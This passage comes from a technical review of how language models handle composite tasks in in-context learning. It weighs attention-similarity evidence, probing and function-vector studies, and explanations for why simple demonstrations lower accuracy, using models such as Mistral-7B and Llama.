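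If the noise were instead confined to ten directions, one of them the direction of the task part, the average similarities would still be 0.918 and 0.900. But the noise along the task direction would have a standard deviation of about 0.95, and the best classifier would be wrong on about 15% of queries. The same two averages are therefore compatible with both perfect and fairly unreliable separation, so they can't be used to determine how well a later layer could tell the queries apart.

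The vectors in Liu and colleagues' experiment probably have a large part in common, because all 200 prompts contain the same 25 demonstrations and the queries have the same layout. The high similarities are also evidence of this, since the average cosine similarity of many vectors is roughly the share of their squared length that they have in common. A shared part did not hide the difference between chains in Hong and colleagues' small model, where puzzles about different chains gave outputs with negative similarities. Their success with the method therefore does not guarantee that it works as well in Mistral-7B.

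The shared part may even lie in very few entries. If one of the 4,096 entries in the example above held all of it, that entry would supply 100 of the 110 units of squared length. Adler and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Timkey and van Schijndel, who found that a few dimensions of a model's vectors dominate similarity measures but contribute little to its behaviour. They also cite a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues on extremely large entries that stay almost constant across contexts. Neither study is specifically about attention outputs, so researchers would have to check whether such entries dominate the outputs of layers 15, 17 and 19.

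For this reason, Adler and colleagues centre their vectors before calculating any similarity, by subtracting the average of all the vectors from each one. In the example, this removes the shared part and leaves a squared length of about 10. The similarity is then 0.10 for queries of the same kind and −0.10 for queries of different kinds, and even a crude heat map would show two blocks. Centring cannot help if an entry is large and also varies a lot for unrelated reasons, but dividing each entry by its standard deviation can.

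Combining heads also makes the similarity matrix weaker evidence. Suppose 32 heads output vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. If two of them switched to new directions for composite queries, at right angles to all the original ones, the layer's outputs for the two kinds of query would still have a cosine similarity of 30/32, or about 0.94.

### What differs between the two composite tasks

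Liu and colleagues found a lower similarity for opposition plus past tense, which shows that their measure can detect some distinctions in Mistral-7B. But the measure may detect past tense much more easily than swap, even in a model that recognises both.

The answer after "output:" begins with the opposite of the first word for `* Rich Humble` and the opposite of the second word for `* Rich Humble #`. A head that picks out the right word each time would copy "Rich" for the simple query and "Humble" for the composite one. The matrix compares this simple query with composite queries that contain other words, such as `* Dry Lie #`, where the head would copy "Lie". On average, "Rich" is about as similar to a second word from another query as to a first word from another query. Pairs of one simple and one composite query would then be about as similar as pairs of the same kind, so the matrix would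 show no blocks even though the head responds correctly to the hash sign every time.

Past tense is different because it changes every composite answer in the same way. If attention carries the information that the answer should be in the past tense, it can add a similar component to all composite outputs, which makes them less similar to the outputs for opposition. The contrast between the two tasks could therefore reflect the kind of operation rather than the model's success. All composite queries also share the instruction to read the second word, so that instruction should leave a consistent trace somewhere. But the trace may be in an earlier layer or in the head's query vector, and the matrix includes neither.

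The tasks also differ in other ways. Xu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B scored 100% on swap alone, 97% on past tense and 61% on opposites, so swap alone is not harder than past tense. But high accuracy on opposition plus past tense suggests that the model finds the expected opposites of the verbs in that task more easily than those of the words used with swap, since every correct answer needs the right opposite.

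Neither Xu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues give an example of a query that combines opposition with past tense. In the code, Liu and colleagues call this task "oppoverb", and they call opposition plus swap "oppopair swap". The names suggest that the first task uses verbs, perhaps one at a time, and the second uses pairs of words. If so, the past-tense queries are shorter, and an extra mark makes up a larger part of them and could affect attention more. The words may also differ between simple and composite queries, which could make the attention outputs differ. The suite's example of opposites is "Above" and "Below", which have no past tense, so simple opposition queries might contain many kinds of words while the composite ones contain only verbs.

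It is also unclear whether the 100 simple queries come from one simple task or both, which affects what the matrix should look like. Suppose a model encodes each mark as 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. Opposition queries are then (1, −1), swap queries (−1, 1) and composite queries (1, 1). The dot product is 2 for two queries of the same task, −2 for an opposition query and a swap query, and 0 for a simple query and a composite one. If half of the simple queries come from each task, their average dot product with one another is 0, the same as with composite queries. Only the composite queries would then stand out as a block in the matrix, even though the model separates all three tasks perfectly.

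With only two composite tasks, any of these differences could explain the result. A third task in the suite, past tense plus swap, would help to tell these explanations apart because it shares one operation with each of the others. Mistral-7B scores 92% on it with ten composite demonstrations and no simple ones. If the matrix reflects recognition, composite queries should differ from both kinds of simple query whenever the model does well on this task. If it mainly detects tense, they should differ from swap queries, which lack the past tense, but resemble past-tense queries.

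### Better versions of the measures

Most of these problems have fairly cheap remedies, since they need only new prompts or a different calculation with the same attention data.

| Remedy | What it would show | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Report each head and query token separately | Whether a few heads favour composite demonstrations where the answer begins | Whether the answer depends on those heads |
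| Centre the vectors | Whether a shared part hides a difference between the groups | Whether later layers use the difference |
| Match the words, length and layout of the queries | Whether the difference comes from the operation and not from the form of the query | Whether the model relates each mark to its step |
| Run a permutation test | Whether the difference is larger than chance would produce | Whether it is large enough to matter |
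| Use several sets and orders of demonstrations | Whether the result depends on one particular prompt | Whether other models behave the same way |
| Repeat the analysis on more tasks and models | Whether similarity falls as accuracy rises | Which of the two causes the other, if either does |

For the permutation test, a researcher would subtract the average similarity of mixed pairs from that of pairs of the same kind. They would then recalculate this difference thousands of times, each time assigning the labels "simple" and "composite" to the queries at random. If random labels almost never give a difference as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it. The researcher must shuffle the labels among queries, not pairs, because the 10,000 mixed pairs come from only 200 queries, and treating the pairs as independent would greatly overstate the evidence. Testing each head separately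 also needs a stricter threshold, because at the usual 5% level about 51 of 1,024 heads would pass by chance.

A significant difference could still come from the extra token in the composite query. Adding a neutral mark to the other query would match their lengths. The opposition demonstrations could all end in a tilde, as in `* Dry Lie ~`, so that the model learns that a tilde changes nothing. The researcher would then compare `* Rich Humble ~` with `* Rich Humble #`, which have the same words and the same number of marks. A second neutral mark would give a baseline for how much the attention output changes when the mark changes but the task doesn't. Because each comparison keeps the words fixed, it could also detect a head that attends to "Humble" instead of "Rich", which the original matrix would probably miss.

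The most useful comparison may be between different orders of the same demonstrations. Liu and colleagues' accuracy test for opposition plus swap already has four orders, with the composite demonstrations first, in the middle, last, or shuffled among the others. The operations, marks and words stay the same across these orders, but the model's success changes. If matched simple and composite queries gave clearly different attention outputs in the orders where the model succeeds, and nearly the same outputs where it fails, the differences between swap and past tense could not explain that pattern.

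## Whether the composition is represented where the maps do not look

The two attention measurements of Liu and colleagues cover five of Mistral-7B's 32 layers. The model might distinguish simple from composite queries, or represent the steps of a composite task, in any of the other layers. Other researchers have searched all the layers of similar models by cutting off attention to the demonstrations, moving vectors between prompts and reading the vectors directly, and they often find the steps. But most of their prompts contain only composite demonstrations, so their results do not show whether a model would connect separate simple demonstrations with those steps.

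### Cutting off the demonstrations layer by layer

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) claim in *Internal Chain-of-Thought* that a model learns the steps of a two-step task from the demonstrations at different depths in the network, then carries them out in sequence as it processes the query. They tested 15 composite tasks on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

| Category | Tasks | Example | Steps in the example |
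|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, then a change of form | 5 | fast → Slow | opposite, capitalise |
| Selection, then knowledge | 4 | artistic, captain, bring → creative | pick the adjective, give a synonym |
| Selection, then a change of form | 2 | spicy, cowardly, hoop → h | pick the last item, give its first letter |
| Knowledge, then translation | 4 | Cenepa River → Pérou | name the country, translate into French |

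Every prompt in the study has five composite demonstrations and no simple ones. The results can therefore contradict the view that these models cannot represent a composition at all, but they cannot show whether the models would use separate demonstrations of opposites and capitalisation, which Liu and colleagues doubt.

The first test checks whether a model learns the steps at different depths. Yang and colleagues block all attention to the demonstrations from a chosen layer on, and repeat this with each layer as the starting point. Information already taken from the demonstrations in earlier layers stays in the model's vectors. If the model learns the whole task at one depth, its answers to "fast" should change directly from nonsense to "Slow" as the block moves to later layers. If it learns the steps at different depths, it should answer "slow" when the block starts within some range of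 layers, because it has learned to give the opposite but not yet to capitalise.

Yang and colleagues find this range on many of the tasks in all four models. Accuracy on the intermediate answer rises, then falls as accuracy on the final answer rises past it. They also ran the same test on 69 longer instructions from the TRACE benchmark, hiding only the constraints on the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began to follow constraints on output format fairly suddenly, between layers 17 and 20, while its compliance with constraints on content and tone improved gradually.

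The crossing curves are good evidence that information about the two steps arrives at different depths, but weaker evidence that the model treats capitalisation as a separate step. Lower case is the natural form for the opposite of a lower-case word, so a model that had only half learned a single combined operation might also write "slow". Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose steps of clearly different types, which probably makes the crossing easier to see.

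The same test would suit the prompts of Liu and colleagues. One could block attention to the demonstrations from each layer onward and see whether the answer to `* Rich Humble #` changes from "Poor Proud" to "Proud Poor" as the starting layer moves later.

### Moving a composite task into a simple prompt

Yang and colleagues' second test asks whether a model stores each step in a form that it can reuse. They run it on 100 composite prompts and average its running vectors at the last token, separately for each layer. They then insert this average into 500 simple queries without demonstrations. If the vector from "fast → Slow" prompts makes the model give plain lower-case opposites, it must carry something specific to that step. The strength of the effect is

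strength = (accuracy with the vector − accuracy without it) / (accuracy with simple demonstrations − accuracy without them)

where the first accuracy comes from the layer that works best. A strength of 1 means that the vector helps as much as five demonstrations of the simple task would.

Yang and colleagues highlight an average of 0.66 over six tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. In their full results, the average over all 15 tasks is 0.60 for that model and 0.48 for Mistral-7B. These averages don't show the large difference between the two steps, which depends on whether the first step selects an item from a list.

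| Model | Nine tasks without selection: first step | Second step | Six tasks with selection: first step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

Both steps reach 0.5 in only 6 of the 60 combinations of task and model. So in most cases the vector transfers one step well and the other badly.

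The high values for the selection tasks are less informative than they look, because both columns for these tasks are what one would expect from a model that never separated the steps. Suppose the composite task is to give the capital of the last country in a list. The simple query for the second step contains only one country, so a vector that encoded the whole task as a single operation would still give the right capital. The same vector would fail the selection step, because it would name a capital when the correct answer is a country.

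For the other nine tasks, the high values for the first step are better evidence. A vector that encoded the whole task would turn "fast" into "Slow", which counts as wrong when the simple task is to give the opposite. So at some layer the vector must trigger the first step alone. The evidence that the second step has its own reusable form is much weaker, and Mistral-7B scores only 0.26 even for the opposites in the "fast → Slow" task.

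### Answers with and without an intermediate value

The claim that models carry out the steps in sequence needs a different test, because the first two tests concern what a model learns from its demonstrations. Yang and colleagues use the logit lens. It takes the vectors of earlier layers and applies the model's last operation, which turns a vector into scores for possible next tokens. When the task is to name a country's capital in lower case, the lens shows how highly "Paris" and "paris" rank at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the capitalised name peaks in the middle layers, and the lower-case answer overtakes it a few layers later. Yang and colleagues report the same order across their tasks.

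In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) find that the intermediate value is often missing. They built 18 two-step tasks, such as giving the Spanish word for a word's opposite or the birth year of a film's director, and put ten examples of the composite task in each prompt. Their main analysis uses the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and covers the 12 tasks on which it answered enough queries correctly.

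When this model translates a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite shows up clearly in the middle layers. When it gives the birth year of a film's director, there is no detectable trace of the director, even if the year is right. In 82% of queries, the trace of the intermediate answer is either strong or almost absent. Khandelwal and Pavlick call answering with such a trace compositional and answering without one direct.

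Accuracy on a task is only weakly related to the strength of the traces of the intermediate fact (r² = 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation). How the model encodes the words predicts these traces better. The model takes the direct route more often when adding one fixed vector to the encoding of the input gives approximately the encoding of the answer (r² = 0.65). A model can therefore use a shortcut for a familiar pair of facts without working out the fact in between.

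They also find clear traces behind some wrong answers. These errors are part of a wider failure, in which models answer each step correctly but get the combination wrong. The 3-billion-parameter model failed this way on 20 to 100% of the relevant queries, depending on the task. On four representative tasks, the rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the 405-billion-parameter one.

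The logit lens alone doesn't show that the model uses the intermediate value. To test this, Khandelwal and Pavlick moved a vector between tasks that share their first step. For example, one task is to translate the opposite of "bogus" into Spanish ("authentic", then "auténtico"), and another is to translate the opposite of "philosophical" into German ("practical", then "praktisch"). One can take a vector from the German prompt, at the point where "practical" is most readable, and insert it while the model processes "bogus" in the Spanish prompt. If the model uses the intermediate value, "práctico" should become more likely, although it is the answer in neither prompt.

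On average, such answers gained 0.20, so the inserted vector contains an opposite that the model can translate. But the original answer lost 0.95, which means the insertion mostly disrupted the model's work instead of redirecting it. The effects also varied between tasks, and between two arithmetic tasks the vector mainly carried over the final answer.

A model that solves `* Rich Humble #` by swapping first might have "Humble" readable in its middle layers just before it answers "Proud". Given these results, the absence of that trace would not show that the model had missed the composition, and a clear trace would not guarantee a correct answer.

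### Adding the vectors of simple tasks

A more direct question is whether the vectors for simple tasks can be combined to produce a composite one. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, first looked for attention heads that carry information about which task a prompt demonstrates. They shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts. If the right answer then became more likely, the head had supplied some of the missing information about the task.

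In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, the average outputs of the 10 most effective of 448 attention heads were added up to form a "function vector". Adding this vector to the model's running vector at the last token raised average accuracy on six tasks, without any demonstrations, from 5.5% to 57.5%. This confirms that the model can act on the content these heads pass on.

Todd and colleagues then combined function vectors for tasks on lists. To make a vector for the capital of the last country in a list, they calculated

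v(last, capital) = v(first, capital) + v(last, copy) − v(first, copy)

Here "copy" means repeating the item unchanged. The subtraction removes what the first two vectors share with copying the first item, which should leave "last" and "capital". The table shows GPT-J's accuracy with ten composite demonstrations, with a function vector taken from such demonstrations, and with the calculated vector.

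| Operation on the last item | Ten demonstrations | Vector from demonstrations | Calculated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| First letter, capitalised | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalised word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |

Vector addition works very well for some operations and hardly at all for others. The task in the last row is the closest to opposition plus swap, whose answer also begins with the opposite of the last word. GPT-J does badly on the last-row task in all three conditions.

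Even the successes do not show that a model would make this combination by itself, because Todd and colleagues chose the vectors and computed the sum. In a mixed prompt, the model would have to keep the information from each group of demonstrations separate, recognise from the marks that the query needs both, and combine them.

These heads cluster in the early and middle layers, and Todd and colleagues add their vectors about a third of the way through the model, which would be around layer 11 of 32. If Mistral-7B is similar, much of the information about the task has already reached the last token before the layers shown in the published maps (15, 17 and 19). This strengthens the worry that the similarity matrix comes too late in the model to show a distinction between simple and composite queries.

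### What a probe can establish

A probe could test for that distinction in the running vector after "output:", whichever layer added it. It can detect distinctions that don't correspond to an obvious next word, which the logit lens would miss. But a probe is a trained classifier, and a powerful one can learn to separate almost any vectors that differ, so high accuracy may reflect the probe's own learning.

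Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose a comparison with random labels. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it wherever the word occurs. The language gives the model no reason to encode these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

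selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A hypothetical probe that scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 97% proves little. Another that scores 95% and 60% would be much more convincing. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective.

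The control assumes that the vectors cannot contain random labels, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. In that study, one probe reached 74% on random parts of speech, although other tests suggested that the probe was highly selective. A label that depends only on the word can be recovered from any vector that identifies the word, so success on the control may be due partly to the vectors and not only to what the probe learned.

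Recent studies design the control around the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which of a model's vectors will lead to a correct answer when inserted into another prompt. Vectors from early positions lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among vectors from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis still outperform this control.

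The probe's obvious shortcut is to detect the extra mark in composite queries. Adding the neutral tilde from the previous section to the simple queries would remove this shortcut. Testing the probe on words it has not seen in training would prevent it from succeeding by memorising words.

### Information that the model leaves unused

Even a well-controlled probe establishes recognition only in the representational sense. A model can represent a structure and still struggle to use it, as Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They place arbitrary words on a grid that the model is not shown, then give it a long sequence of words produced by walking from neighbour to neighbour. After enough steps, the model's vectors for neighbouring words are close together, as on the grid. The prompt then gives examples of a rule,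 such as replacing each word with the one two places below it, and the model has to apply the rule to a new word.

Four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters did poorly at this, scoring about 40% at best, on the smallest grid. When Lepori and colleagues instead wrote out the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The models had encoded the grid during the walk and could learn the rule, but they mostly failed to combine the two. Commercial reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better but were still unreliable.

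Part of the explanation is that the vectors for the same words reflected the grid less accurately in the examples of the rule than during the walk. A probe applied to the walk would have detected the grid but missed that the information became less accurate where the model had to use it. In a composite prompt, a model could likewise encode "replace each word by its opposite" at the opposition demonstrations without carrying it over to the composite query.

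### Learning to follow the relevant chain

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer model with one attention head per layer and observed what changed inside it as it learned to pick out the relevant part of a prompt. Each prompt contains five chains of two links. A simpler prompt with two chains might list A→B, D→E, B→C and E→F, followed by a question about A. The right answer is C, and the chain from D to F is a distraction.

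For roughly the first 400 training steps, the model learns only to guess among the ends of the chains. In the last layer, the final token attends equally to every letter that follows an arrow, here B, E, C and F, but the value vectors lower the scores of half of these letters. The value vector for C raises the score of C and lowers that of B, because B also begins a link. The same happens with F and E, so C and F end up about equally likely.

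After about 800 steps, accuracy rises abruptly to nearly 100% and the attention pattern changes. The first two layers now work like an induction head, so the final A attends to B, the letter that followed it earlier. The third layer uses B to find C in the same way, so attention now follows only the relevant chain.

The uniform map from early training correctly suggested that the model could not tell the relevant chain from the distracting one, but it did not show that the model could already tell the end of a chain from its middle.

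Guo and colleagues think that Llama2-7B is stuck at the guessing stage. Adding one distracting chain halves the probability of the right answer, as guessing between two chains would. After further training on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain, the model also handled prompts with up to five chains in total. These results fit their explanation, but they mainly concern the model's answers, and other mechanisms could produce the same probabilities.

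### Prompts that contain the simple tasks as well

In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) provide the closest positive case to Liu and colleagues' experiment. They trained small eight-layer models on prompts that demonstrate two simple tasks and then their combination. Each simple task raises a hidden number to the power x and keeps the remainder after division by 59. The combination uses the result of one power as the exponent of the other. If the hidden numbers are 2 and 6 and x is 3, the first step gives 2³ = 8, and 6⁸ leaves a remainder of 4.

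In one version, each prompt has ten demonstrations of each simple task followed by four composite ones. The model could often answer the first composite query, before any composite demonstration, on pairs of hidden numbers that did not appear in training. At that point, probes could recover both the intermediate result and the second hidden number, with a shuffled-label control as the baseline. They recovered much less of this information from models trained without the simple tasks in the same prompt.

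Lee and colleagues then gave the simple demonstrations different hidden numbers from the composite ones. The model failed, even with more composite demonstrations. Its answers depended on the simple demonstrations, which is evidence that the model used the information as well as representing it.

The link weakened when composite demonstrations were plentiful. Models trained with four demonstrations of each simple task and 16 composite ones still encoded the intermediate result at the first composite query. At later queries, the probes recovered much less of it, and the models could improve somewhat even when the simple demonstrations were mismatched. These models seem to have started by doing the composite task in two steps, then learned it directly from its own demonstrations.

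A language model of this type can therefore connect simple demonstrations with the steps of a composite task. But Lee and colleagues presented the tasks in the same order and with the same relation between them in every training prompt, so training strongly encouraged the models to learn the connection. Mistral-7B had no such training for the shuffled demonstrations and arbitrary marks that Liu and colleagues used. It may well represent giving opposites as a separate step, as it seems to do to some extent in the "fast → Slow" task, and still learn nothing about that step from `* Dry Lie`.

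The mismatch test would be a good way to find out. The asterisk could stand for the past tense in the simple demonstrations and for opposition in the composite ones. If a model's correct composite answers stayed the same, it was probably not using the simple demonstrations for that step, even if a probe could clearly decode the step from its vectors.

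## Why simple demonstrations lower accuracy

The strength of the attention evidence depends heavily on the models' answers. Accuracy on composite queries usually falls when the prompt contains more demonstrations of the simple tasks, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to models failing to recognise the composition. If another explanation fits the answers better, their interpretation of the high attention similarities in three layers of Mistral-7B loses much of its support.

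Simple demonstrations could lower accuracy for at least four reasons. The model may be unable to tell simple tasks from composite ones. It may rely on demonstrations whose marks resemble those of the query, and `* Rich Humble #` shares a mark with every demonstration of opposition and swap. Each task may influence the answer in proportion to how many demonstrations it has. Or the model may recognise that the query is composite but be unable to identify which demonstrations belong to which step.

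The table gives the expected effect of three prompt changes on how much simple demonstrations lower accuracy. Its last row gives the results.

| Explanation | Composite task gets marks of its own | Every demonstration gets a task tag | Every demonstration shows its step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | harm disappears if the model notices the new marks | harm disappears if the model uses the tags | harm disappears |
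| Symbol matching | harm disappears | harm shrinks, since the shared marks remain | harm shrinks |
| Mixing by numbers | harm stays | harm stays | harm stays |
| Missing step assignment | harm disappears, since nothing links the query to the simple tasks | harm stays | simple demonstrations begin to help |
| Result | harm nearly disappears | accuracy rises, but harm stays | simple demonstrations help most models |

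These are the predictions of each explanation in its pure form. A real model could easily have more than one of these problems.

### New marks and new content

Liu and colleagues changed the composite demonstrations in two ways, using capitalisation as an unrelated task. They left the demonstrations of opposition and swap unchanged.

| Version | Composite demonstration | Query | Expected answer |
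|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `* Eager Proud #` → Humble Listless | `* Rich Humble #` | Proud Poor |
| New marks | `( Eager Proud )` → Humble Listless | `( Rich Humble )` | Proud Poor |
| New content | `* Accept Low #` → ACCEPT LOW | `* Rich Humble #` | RICH HUMBLE |

They ran both versions on four composite tasks, with two or five composite demonstrations. With new marks, adding simple demonstrations had little effect on accuracy. Mixing by numbers cannot explain this, because the number of demonstrations of each task had not changed. Symbol matching explains it well, because no simple demonstration contains a bracket. Confusion remains possible only in a weaker form, in which models miss one extra mark but detect a completely different pair.

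The new marks also have no connection to opposition or swap, so a model can treat the bracketed task as a single new operation without combining the two. The result therefore shows when simple demonstrations stop interfering, but not whether a model could have used them.

With new content, adding simple demonstrations still lowered accuracy on average, in roughly the same way as before. The trend changed for some models, and Liu and colleagues accept that content also plays a role, though a smaller and less clear one. They conclude that models match a query to demonstrations largely by its marks.

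But the scoring makes the version with new content hard to interpret. A model that learned opposition and swap from the simple demonstrations and combined them correctly would answer "Proud Poor", which is marked wrong. Accuracy could therefore fall because simple demonstrations distract the model, or because they teach it to compose. This version is close to the mismatch test proposed at the end of the previous section, so the existing answers may already help distinguish these explanations. One would only have to count the "Proud Poor" answers and check whether they increase with the number of simple demonstrations.

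### Tags that leave the marks in place

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues added the tag "simple1", "simple2" or "composite" to every demonstration and to the query. The prompts had five composite demonstrations. The table gives accuracy averaged over all tasks and all numbers of simple demonstrations.

| Model | Without tags | With tags | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 53.4% | 64.8% | 11.4 |
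| Llama-13B | 69.7% | 72.1% | 2.4 |
| Llama-30B | 79.0% | 81.4% | 2.4 |
| Llama-65B | 74.9% | 75.7% | 0.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 70.0% | 76.4% | 6.4 |
| Llama2-13B | 82.1% | 82.2% | 0.1 |
| Llama2-70B | 86.0% | 87.0% | 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 82.3% | 4.1 |
| Mistral-8x7B | 82.0% | 84.0% | 2.0 |

Liu and colleagues describe the gains as 1 to 5 percent, although they range from 0.1 to 11.4 points. Every model improved, which suggests some of the original errors came from confusing the tasks. But accuracy still fell as the number of simple demonstrations grew.

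That is hard to explain by confusion alone. The tags mark which demonstrations are of the same kind as the query. If the model's only difficulty had been telling them apart, and it used the tags, it should not have done worse with 30 demonstrations of each simple task than with two.

Some confusion may remain because models use the tags only some of the time. This is plausible for models that gained little from the tags. A better test would compare how steeply accuracy falls with and without tags, especially for Llama-7B, which clearly benefits from them. If its accuracy fell just as steeply in both cases, partial use of the tags would be a poor explanation.

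The tagged prompts still use the asterisk and the hash sign in both simple and composite demonstrations, while the bracketed prompts do not. Changing the marks nearly removed the drop in accuracy, but adding tags did not. This suggests that the shared marks matter more than missing information about the task. The comparison is imperfect because the tag experiment averages over nine composite tasks and the bracket experiment over four.

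### Several tasks in one answer

The idea that models mix tasks has independent support. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts with 20 demonstrations of each of several tasks in random order, followed by a query that fitted all of them. They measured the probability that the models gave to each task's correct answer. For example, some demonstrations gave the sum of two numbers in digits, and others gave it in English, French or Spanish words. For the query "91 + 83", Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%.

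If models mixed tasks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, each task would get 25%, so that account is only roughly right even here. In another set of tasks, models had to give the first or last letter of a word, in upper or lower case. All three models gave the last letter almost no probability, although it had as many demonstrations as the first. A task that is hard for a model can therefore get much less than its share. This may be one reason why opposition plus swap, which is so hard for models, gets less probability than its simple tasks.

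Mixing tasks is a reasonable response to these prompts because nothing in the query indicates which task to do. In Liu and colleagues' prompts, the marks do indicate the task, so any influence from a simple task is a mistake. The two results are compatible if models mix tasks but give more weight to demonstrations whose marks resemble the query's.

A simple formula shows what this would mean. Suppose the prompt has c composite demonstrations and k demonstrations of each of two simple tasks, and each simple demonstration counts for a fraction w of a composite one. The composite task's share is then

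share = c / (c + 2kw)

The table applies this to prompts with two composite demonstrations. The values of w are made up.

| Weight of a simple demonstration (w) | Share with 2 of each simple task | Share with 30 of each simple task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 77% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Setting w = 1 gives mixing by numbers, which predicts a much larger drop in accuracy than models show. With a smaller w, accuracy can stay high even when simple demonstrations greatly outnumber composite ones. Tags would lower w, but not to zero, so accuracy would rise but simple demonstrations would still reduce it somewhat. Brackets would bring w close to zero.

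This fits the results, but a formula with an adjustable weight can fit many results. Whatever the weight, though, the formula predicts the same share whenever the ratio of k to c is the same, as it is for 5 simple demonstrations per task and 1 composite, 10 and 2, or 25 and 5. Liu and colleagues tested all three combinations. Accuracy might rise slightly from the first to the last because models also learn the operations better from longer prompts, but a large difference would count against the formula.

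Counting answers can miss such a mixture. Xiong and colleagues find that a model tends to follow only one task after the first token, which they call generation collapse. The first word of the answer to `* Rich Humble #` would be "Proud" for both operations, "Poor" for opposition alone and "Humble" for swap alone. If these had probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, a model that always chose the most likely word would answer correctly, and its accuracy would not show the mixture. Measuring the three probabilities would show the effect of extra simple demonstrations before any answer changed.

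Xiong and colleagues also extracted a vector from Llama-3 8B that represents the demonstrated task. For mixed prompts, this vector lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, roughly in proportion to each task's share of the demonstrations. Inserting a weighted average of two task vectors made the model mix the two answers, but also give more probability to irrelevant answers. Such a mixed task vector may be part of what the attention outputs in the similarity matrix share.

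### The order of the demonstrations

Mixing by numbers also predicts that the order of the demonstrations makes no difference. Liu and colleagues found that order had a large effect on opposition plus swap, which is evidence against any explanation based only on the numbers of demonstrations. If the drop in accuracy disappeared when the composite demonstrations came last, for instance, a preference for recent demonstrations would be part of the cause.

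Order matters much less in some other prompts. Chen and colleagues, whose prompts combine descriptions of skills with worked solutions, tested ChatGPT on school maths problems with the solutions in three random orders. Accuracy varied only between 86.9% and 87.8%. All the worked solutions show the same kind of problem as the query, so reordering them does not bring a competing task closer to the query.

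### An error in the second step

Writing out the intermediate result should make composition easier, because the model then has to apply only one operation at a time. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding the intermediate result to each composite demonstration, a technique known as chain of thought. The demonstration for `* Rich Humble #` now shows `Poor Proud #` before the answer, "Proud Poor". The intermediate result drops the asterisk because the words have already been replaced with their opposites, but keeps the hash sign because they still have to be swapped.

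Simple demonstrations still lowered accuracy with these prompts. Liu and colleagues report that models typically wrote two steps but sometimes performed the wrong operation in one of them. For `* Grow Respect #`, a model correctly wrote `Shrink Disrespect #` but then gave "Respect Grow" instead of "Disrespect Shrink".

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model applied both operations in the second step. Taking the opposites of "Shrink Disrespect" gives "Grow Respect", and swapping these words gives "Respect Grow". But swapping the words of the original query also gives "Respect Grow", so the model may have chosen the right operation and applied it to the wrong line.

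The example cannot distinguish these possibilities, because taking the opposite twice restores the original word. Combining past tense with swap could distinguish them. For "pay grow", the intermediate result is "paid grew" and the right answer is "grew paid". A model that returned to the original words would output "grow pay". A model that applied both operations to "paid grew" would still output "grew paid", because both words are already in the past tense.

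On either interpretation, confusion does not naturally explain this error. The model took the opposites first, kept the hash sign and wrote a second step, as expected if it had recognised the query as composite. Symbol matching does not explain the error easily either, because `Shrink Disrespect #` has exactly the same form as a swap demonstration. The model seems not to have connected the second step with the right operation or the right input. This is only one example, though, and Liu and colleagues do not count such errors. It would help to know whether models write only one step for simple queries in the same prompts.

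### Labelling the steps

If models have trouble assigning demonstrations to steps, showing them which step each demonstration belongs to should help. Liu and colleagues do this with a format called expanded chain of thought (ExpCoT). It treats a simple demonstration as a composite one with a missing part and marks that part with three question marks.

| Demonstration | Step1 | Step2 | Step3 |
|---|---|---|---|
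| Opposition | `* Dry Lie` | Wet Stand | ??? |
| Swap | ??? | `Sad Less #` | Less Sad |
| Both | `* Rich Humble #` | `Poor Proud #` | Proud Poor |

The labels refer to the states of the text, so opposition turns Step1 into Step2, and swap turns Step2 into Step3. The model no longer has to infer from the marks where each operation belongs.

The next table gives accuracy averaged over the nine tasks, with 30 demonstrations of each simple task and two composite ones. "Plain" means prompts without intermediate results.

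| Model | Plain | Chain of thought | ExpCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 32.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama2-7B | 49.6% | 45.9% | 47.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.1% | 64.9% | 74.3% |
| Mistral-8x7B | 71.2% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
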